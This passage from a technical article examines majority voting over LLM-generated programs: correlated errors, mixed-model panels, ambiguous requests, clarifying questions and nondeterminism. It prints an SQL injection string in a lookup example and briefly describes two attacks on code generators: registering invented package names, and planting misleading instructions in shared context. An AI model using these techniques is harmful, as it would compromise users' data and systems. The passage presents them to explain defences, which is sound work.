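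Missed edge cases are a third cause. Programmers working separately often forget the same boundary conditions, and a generator trained on their code will probably omit them too. Tests written from the specification should cover empty inputs, equal values and the limits of every range. But in Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight program versions, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Knight and Leveson think this makes sense, because people who write tests can overlook the same things as people who write programs.

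Test inputs can also make different errors look like a shared one. For the generator with six wrong behaviours at 10% each, if the inputs fail to separate five of them, those five form one cluster with 50% of the programs and outvote the correct 40%. In the meetings example, random times would rarely touch, so the programs with `<=` and `<` would end up in the same cluster and the tie-break would choose between them. Mutation testing can reveal such gaps. The tester makes a small change to a program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checks whether any input now gives a different result. If none does, the inputs cannot detect that error.

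### When the minority is right

A reviewer who examines why answers disagree can sometimes overrule a wrong majority. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics and general questions, using small models of three to eight billion parameters. Their system arranges the models' reasoning steps in a tree and finds where the paths diverge. Another model then compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses which branch to follow.

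When the majority was wrong but a minority answer was right, the system chose the right answer 65% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. A majority vote scores zero on such cases by definition. The gain across all questions was much smaller, about 3.2 points on average, partly because only some questions are of this kind.

Yang and colleagues also warn that a model acting as reviewer may favour a popular answer even when the evidence for it is weaker, and they train their reviewer to resist this. A similar review of code could start from an input on which two behavioural clusters give different outputs. The reviewer, whether a person or a model, would see the input and both outputs but not the cluster sizes. This works only if at least one program in the pool behaves differently from the majority.

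### How many independent votes a pool is worth

Across many tasks, shared errors appear as correlation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same tasks. A group of $n$ voters then has an effective number of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 voters with $\rho = 0.1$, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation even a million voters would be worth no more than 10 independent ones.

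The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much from task to task, but does not predict how often the vote is right. Suppose a generator is correct 95% of the time on half its tasks and 55% of the time on the other half. The correlation between its programs' errors is 0.21, so the formula counts them as at most 4.7 independent votes, however many there are. Yet a vote among enough programs gets every task right, because the correct behaviour always has a majority. Aksu shows that correlation puts a lasting limit on majority voting only if the voters' accuracy is below one half on some tasks.

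Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to language models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the reference labels on items where a biased group of judges already supported the losing response. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority decisions had become less reliable.

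The correlation also affects how testers should report results. When Hossain and colleagues treated 1,000 votes on 100 items as independent, they found a significant difference between two systems in 79% of their samples, compared with 52% when they counted each item once. Similarly, ten programs for each of 100 tasks are not 1,000 independent observations of a code generator.

### Whether different models fail differently

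A natural remedy is to take programs from several models. The available correlations from 2026 suggest that this helps, but that separately trained models are far from guaranteed to make independent errors.

| Voters | Task | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model (Liu) | Mathematics and science | 0.68 |
| Three Qwen models (Liu) | Mathematics and science | 0.52 |
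| Four models from different developers (Liu) | Mathematics and science | 0.47 |
| Five open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Judging responses | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Judging responses | 0.56 |

None of these figures is about code. A judge choosing between two responses can be wrong in only one way, so wrong judges always agree. Because wrong programs can differ from each other, the same correlation does less harm in code generation.

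The three models in the last row were right 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Goel and others, which found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable. Better models therefore leave fewer errors for a vote to correct, but the remaining ones may be harder to find by voting.

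Mixed panels can still be much better than repeated sampling. By the formula, four models with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to 1.66 independent voters, while any number of samples from one model with a correlation of 0.68 is equivalent to at most 1.47. In Liu's experiments on a 2024 mathematics competition, a panel of four models, with one answer from each, solved 70% of the problems, while a vote over 32 answers from one of those models solved 43%.

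However, that set has only 30 problems, and the single model may have been weaker than the others. When Liu compared panels of equal size and average accuracy, mixing models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on the same competition. On the 2025 competition and the science questions, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

Liu also ran a small experiment on code. Four models each wrote one program for each of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, and the panel returned a program from the largest behavioural cluster. The returned program passed the tests on 95.2% of the 147 tasks where all four programs behaved alike, and on 52.9% of the 17 tasks where they did not. Programs were therefore more likely to be correct when all four agreed, but seven of the panel's 15 wrong programs came from tasks with no disagreement.

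The panel solved 90.9% of the tasks, while its best member solved 93.3%. A user who knows which model is best may do better using it alone. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off among judges. Adding five open models to six stronger ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 93.3% for the three models in the last row of the table. On another dataset, the mixed group was the most accurate.

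For code, the strongest evidence for mixing models is still the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a second model helped most when the main model was small. Before relying on a mixed panel, a user can run it on a few dozen tasks with trusted tests and count how often the models fail in the same way.

### Agreement on insecure code

Programs can agree on every ordinary input while one of them has a serious security hole. These two functions look up a user by name in a database:

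```
def find_user_1(db, name):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'").fetchall()

def find_user_2(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchall()
```

Both functions return the same result for the name `alice`. The first function pastes the name into the database command, so a name can change what the command does. If an attacker enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row and the function returns every user's id. The second function passes the name separately, so the database treats it only as text. Given the same input, this function returns an empty list unless a user has that name.

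With ordinary names as inputs, both functions belong to the same behavioural cluster. A rule that returns the shortest program in the cluster would choose the first function, whose body is one character shorter.

Adding the attack to the test inputs would separate the two forms, but it would not show which one is safe. If 40 of 50 candidates use the first form, the vote still returns an insecure program. The test needs an expected result, which here is that a name matching nobody returns no rows. A static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, can also flag commands assembled from user input.

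Some weaknesses never affect the output. For example, a program may check a secret token with `==`, which can stop at the first character that differs. An attacker who measures the response time may be able to guess the token piece by piece. A comparison that always takes the same time returns the same answers, so an execution fingerprint cannot distinguish the two. Finding this kind of fault takes security analysis or a reviewer who knows what to look for.

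### Invented packages that recur

Code generators sometimes import a package that does not exist. An attacker can register the package's name and publish malicious code under it. This works best if the generator repeatedly produces the same name.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested how often models repeat the same invented package name. They reran 500 prompts that had led models to invent a package, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% in none. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. Because invented names can recur across runs, repetition is not evidence that a package is real.

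If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, running the program exposes the error because the import fails. If an attacker has registered the name and the sandbox installs missing packages automatically, the program may run and return correct results while the package steals data. All the candidates that use the package would then give matching results. Checking the public registry would not catch the problem, since the attacker's package would be listed there. A safer system installs only packages from an approved list and has a person review any new name.

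### Misleading material in the shared context

The prompt for a real task often includes existing code, documentation or web pages along with the request, and every candidate depends on this material. Suppose an outdated comment in a project describes a payment function as taking euros, although it now takes cents. All 50 candidates may pass it euros, and candidates from other models may do the same, because the models were all given the same comment. If a model also writes the test inputs and expected outputs from this context, the incorrect programs will probably pass the tests.

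Sampling cannot correct an error that most candidates share, because the samples are independent only given their shared context. Yang and colleagues list a shared prompt, along with shared training data, as a reason models reinforce each other's mistakes. An attacker can exploit this by placing a misleading comment or instruction in a document included in the shared context.

N-version programming has the same weakness, since the versions usually start from one specification. Knight and Leveson describe two attempts to avoid it. In one, engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. In the other, the researchers used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three, so only the wording was independent.

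A system can look for such errors by generating some candidates without the extra material, or with documents from a different source, and comparing their behaviour with the rest. A difference shows that the material affected the result, and a person can then check whether it was right. In the payment example, running the program against a test copy of the real payment function would also expose the error, because a charge of 20 euros would arrive as 20 cents.

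## When disagreement is not an error

Shared errors make wrong programs look right, but correct programs can also look wrong when they disagree with each other. A tester may then report a fault that does not exist, or a vote may split the correct programs into groups that are each smaller than a group of wrong programs.

### A request with two readings

Suppose a user asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer. The request does not specify what to do with 2.5, which is equally close to 2 and 3. Both of these programs are reasonable:

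```
def round_1(x): return math.floor(x + 0.5)   # halves go up: 2.5 becomes 3
def round_2(x): return round(x)              # halves go to the even number: 2.5 becomes 2
```

Valentin and colleagues write that error detection based on incoherence "never produces false positives". Their proof assumes one correct output for each input and a known set of valid inputs. The rounding request violates the first assumption.

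Suppose half of the generated programs follow each rule, and 10% of the test inputs are numbers such as 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5, on which the rules differ. (They agree on 1.5, which both round to 2.) Two random programs follow different rules half of the time, so the incoherence is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The theorem then implies an error of at least 0.025. But if the user would accept either rule, the error is zero, so the measured incoherence is a false alarm.

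One reply is that the disagreement still reveals a gap in the specification. If the user had one rule in mind, that rule is the correct function and the theorem holds. The programs that use the other rule are wrong on 10% of inputs, so the error is 0.05. If the user never thought about halves, they may want to choose a rule before the function handles money.

This is a good defence of the method, but it means the tester can no longer conclude from an alarm that a program is wrong, only that either a program or the request needs attention. The defence also fails when the user has no preference, because then the request has no gap to fill. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the task descriptions in their benchmarks may be ambiguous.

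### How closely ambiguity and disagreement are linked

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming tasks to make them ambiguous and sampled five programs for each version. They measured how often two programs passed different tests. On HumanEval tasks, this conflict rate rose from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4 and from 6.8% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

Ambiguity therefore increases disagreement, but disagreement is also common on clear requests. If half of all requests were ambiguous, about one-third of GPT-4's conflicting pairs would still come from clear ones. A system that asked the user a question after every conflict would often do so when the request was clear and the conflict came from the system's own mistake.

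Ambiguous requests can also produce no disagreement at all. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the example of an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The description does not specify whether decimal numbers count:

```
max(x for x in lst if isinstance(x, int))            # what the tests expect
max(x for x in lst if isinstance(x, (int, float)))   # what Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose
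```

Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs followed the second reading every time. Across the three models in the study, the sampled programs all shared one wrong behaviour on about 10% of the original MBPP tasks, and on over 50% of some deliberately underspecified versions. Some of these versions leave out a requirement that no programmer could have guessed. Such errors are hardly the model's fault, but the user gets no warning of them because the programs agree.

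### Turning disagreement into a question

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement to decide when to ask the user for help. The system samples several programs, runs them on generated inputs, and treats the request as ambiguous if any outputs differ. It then groups the programs by behaviour and gives a language model one from each group. The model identifies which part of the request could explain the difference and writes questions about it. The system adds the questions and the user's answers to the request and generates a new program.

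With GPT-4, the system flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks and asked an average of 2.85 questions per flagged task. Ten people answered the questions, three per task. The share of tasks solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, or by about 42 tasks.

The participants saw the unit tests for each task, though, so they could answer more precisely than most users and may have passed on details that the questions did not ask for. The gain was similar (8.7 points) on a version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per task, so it probably did not come only from participants revealing a few expected outputs.

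A later system, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), checks each question before asking it. It starts with a broad list of questions, each with two plausible answers. A model removes questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, CONTRA generates three programs under each answer and runs all six on at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

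For the rounding function, one question might be whether to round halves up or to the nearest even number. For the input 2.5, the three programs for the first answer might return 3, 3 and 2, because one of them doesn't follow the instruction. The programs for the second answer might all return 2. The stable outputs for the two answers, 3 and 2, differ, so CONTRA keeps the question despite the faulty program. A question about which library to use would probably lead to the same outputs under both answers, so CONTRA would drop it.

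Fang and colleagues compared several methods on 419 underspecified tasks and 80 fully specified ones, with up to five questions per task. Precision is the share of questions that matched a new question on the benchmark's reference list, and recall is the share of reference questions that the system asked. These are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
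|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

About five of every six questions from ClarifyGPT did not match any on the reference list. Fang and colleagues attribute this to disagreements that come from programming mistakes rather than unclear requests. CONTRA did much better, but it still missed most of the reference questions. Its execution check improves precision but also removes some good questions. Without the check, precision for GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, while recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%.

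Asking a model directly whether a request is ambiguous may be no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, so a model that called every request ambiguous would have a precision of 50%. Claude 3.5 detected 97% of the HumanEval requests with an ambiguous word, but its precision was 50.8%, which means it also flagged about 94% of the clear requests.

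Other recent methods also look for ambiguity without waiting for samples to disagree. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a method that lists the points a request leaves open, then asks the model for two programs that differ on one of them. This could expose the choice in the mixed-list task, where ordinary sampling gives the same reading every time. However, the method misses any open point it doesn't list.

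The form of the question also matters, because a user may find it hard to compare two programs but easy to choose between two results. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents a method that finds a region of inputs where the remaining programs behave differently, groups the programs by their behaviour there, and turns the groups into a few multiple-choice answers. For the rounding function, the region would be the numbers exactly halfway between two integers.

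A system can also rewrite the request without consulting the user. SpecFix, from *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), revises a description so that the generated programs behave alike and match the description's examples. This works well if an example settles the ambiguity. But if the only example rounds 2.3 to 2, it is consistent with either rule for rounding halves, and the repair could remove the disagreement by choosing the rule the user did not want.

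### Several valid answers

Some tasks are perfectly clear but allow more than one answer. Suppose the task is to find any shortest path from A to D, and roads connect A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D. Two otherwise identical breadth-first searches can visit the neighbours in a different order:

```
for n in graph[node]:             # finds A, B, D
for n in reversed(graph[node]):   # finds A, C, D
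```

When a task has two correct paths as answers, exact clustering can choose a wrong one. If three of ten programs return the first path, three return the second, and four return the incorrect path A, D, the incorrect path wins by four votes to three. Ravuri and Amarasinghe avoided this problem by leaving out tasks with more than one correct answer.

A better remedy is a checker that accepts any valid answer. The system can replace each path with a summary before it compares the programs:

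```
def summary(graph, path, start, goal):
    legal = (bool(path) and path[0] == start and path[-1] == goal
             and all(b in graph.get(a, ()) for a, b in zip(path, path[1:])))
    return len(path) if legal else "invalid"
```

The six correct programs now form one group with the result 3, and the other four are invalid. This checker confirms that a path is legal but not that it is the shortest. Comparing the candidates' paths can help, because any shorter legal path proves a longer one wrong. If every program misses the shortest path, the checker will not detect the error.

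### Inputs outside the intended domain

Correct programs may also disagree on inputs that the task excludes, as A and B from the odd-numbers example did on [1.5]. These two functions both compute the average of a non-empty list:

```
def average_1(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)
def average_2(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0
```

For an empty list, the first program raises an error and the second returns 0. Neither is wrong, because the task does not specify the output for that input.

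Input generators easily produce such cases. The prompt that Jiang and colleagues used to generate inputs for SemanticVote suggests `None` and mixed types, which many tasks do not allow. ClarifyGPT first has a model write valid inputs because ordinary generators often violate a task's rules, which Mu and colleagues illustrate with a task that requires balanced parentheses. It then alters those inputs automatically. These changes can delete or repeat part of a string, which could turn the valid input `(())` into the invalid `(()`.

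A validity filter can remove these inputs before the programs run:

```
def valid(s):
    depth = 0
    for c in s:
        depth += 1 if c == "(" else -1
        if depth < 0: return False
    return depth == 0
```

The input filter should be based on the task description. If it is too strict, it will remove the edge cases that distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. If the description does not settle whether an input is valid, that is another question for the system to ask the user.

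### Rounding and order

Two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then change the last digit:

```
0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3    # 0.6000000000000001
0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1    # 0.6
```

SemanticVote's rounding to six decimal places fixes this example but not every case. The numbers 0.1234564999 and 0.1234565001 are almost equal, but they round to 0.123456 and 0.123457. Rounding can also hide real differences between very small numbers, since 0.0000001 and 0.0000004 both become zero.

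A tolerance avoids the first problem by accepting any two results that are close enough, but it does not always produce clear clusters. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 does not match 1.016. A system that scores pairs of programs can use these matches directly, while a system that forms exact clusters needs a rule for the middle value.

The order of items in an output raises a similar issue. One ambiguous request from Yang and colleagues is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it." They give two readings, which amount to these programs:

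```
def unique_1(l): return sorted(set(l))
def unique_2(l): return list(set(l))
```

They report that the second returns [4, 3, 1, 2, 5] for the list [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1]. In standard Python, both programs return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], because a set of these integers happens to come out in ascending order. The programs do differ on the list [1, 8], for which the second returns [8, 1].

If order does not matter, the system can sort all outputs before it compares them. But if the user wanted a sorted list, this step would hide the fault in a program that returns an unsorted one.

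### Randomness, time and outside state

The second program above can even give different results for the same input on different runs. If the list contains strings, the order of the set usually changes each time Python starts. Setting Python's hash seed to a fixed value prevents this.

A fixed seed makes a program repeatable, but it does not always make two programs comparable. Both of these functions return a shuffled copy of a list:

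```
def shuffle_1(xs): ys = list(xs); random.shuffle(ys); return ys
def shuffle_2(xs): return random.sample(xs, len(xs))
```

Two correct shuffle functions can return different orders even with the same seed, because they use the random numbers differently. A checker can confirm that each output contains the same items as the input, but testing whether all orders are equally likely requires comparing many runs.

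Time and stored data cause the same trouble. A function that computes a person's age can give different answers before and after midnight, so the sandbox should supply a fixed date. This function reads a number from a file and saves the next one:

```
def next_id(path):
    n = int(open(path).read()) + 1
    open(path, "w").write(str(n))
    return n
```

If the file starts at 0 and five identical copies of the program run one after another, they return 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Exact clustering would treat these as five different behaviours, so each run needs a fresh copy of the file.

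A simple precaution is to run every program twice on the same input from the same starting state. If the two outputs differ, the program's differences from other programs are not reliable evidence of a fault. DiffCodeGen can mistake correct programs for outliers when they involve randomness, timestamps or concurrency, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Jiang and colleagues report the same weakness in SemanticVote but did not test fixed seeds as a remedy.

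### Voting on changes to a repository

Many requests are for a change to an existing project rather than a new function, so the output is a patch, a set of edits to one or more files. Two patches may change different files or add functions with different names, so there may be no shared function to call with the same inputs.

The simplest way to vote is to apply each patch, normalise the resulting code by removing comments and differences in layout, and count identical results. The system can also run the project's existing tests, called regression tests, and discard patches that break something that used to work. For direct evidence about the requested change, a model can write a reproduction test, which should fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed.

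Suppose a search function crashes when the name is empty, and the user wants it to return an empty list. A model writes ten patches (the example is made up):

| Change | Patches | Regression tests | Result for an empty name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if not name: return None` | 4 | pass | `None` |
| `if not name: return []` | 3 | pass | `[]` |
| `if name == "": return []` | 2 | pass | `[]` |
| Only a comment | 1 | pass | crash |

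A vote on text returns the first patch, which is wrong. None of the regression tests covers an empty name, so even the patch that changes nothing passes them. A reproduction test that expects `[]` leaves only the five correct patches, and a vote among those returns the second.

The two correct versions still differ when the name is `None`. The version in the second row returns an empty list, while the one in the third may crash. The user asked only about empty names, so this difference doesn't prove that either version is wrong. The user would have to say which behavior they want.

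Both kinds of test can mislead. An old regression test may expect the behaviour that the user wants to change, so a correct patch would fail it. A reproduction test comes from the same model as the patches, so it can be based on the same misreading of the request. Checking that the test fails on the old code removes tests unrelated to the problem, but a test that expects `None` would pass this check and favour the wrong patch.

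Comparing patches through tests also loses detail. For a single function, a system can compare exact outputs on hundreds of generated inputs. But a test usually records only pass or fail, so different wrong results look the same, as they do in CodeT. Running a large project's tests can also take far longer than calling one function, which limits how many patches a system can compare.

### Side effects and interfaces

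A program's return value may also matter less than its side effects. If a user asks for a function that closes an account, one program may delete the account from the database and another may mark it as inactive, yet both can return `True`. To detect the difference, the system has to compare the database after each run, along with any files written or messages sent. It should run the programs against test copies of outside services, so that no candidate sends a real email or payment.

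Generating inputs automatically is harder for such programs. He and colleagues note that their fuzzer struggles with file handles, network connections and database cursors. To test a function, DiffCodeGen needs a small program called a driver, which turns random bytes into valid arguments. A model failed to write a working driver for 3.4% to 8.1% of contest tasks, depending on the set-up, although such tasks usually take simple arguments. When this happens, the tool returns one of its candidates without comparing them.

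User interfaces are harder still to compare. Two correct web forms can differ in layout, colours and code, so comparing screenshots would raise many false alarms. A system can instead carry out the same actions on both forms, such as entering an invalid date and pressing the submit button, then compare any errors shown and data saved. But a script that looks for a button labelled "Submit" will fail on a form that labels it "Send", even if the form works.
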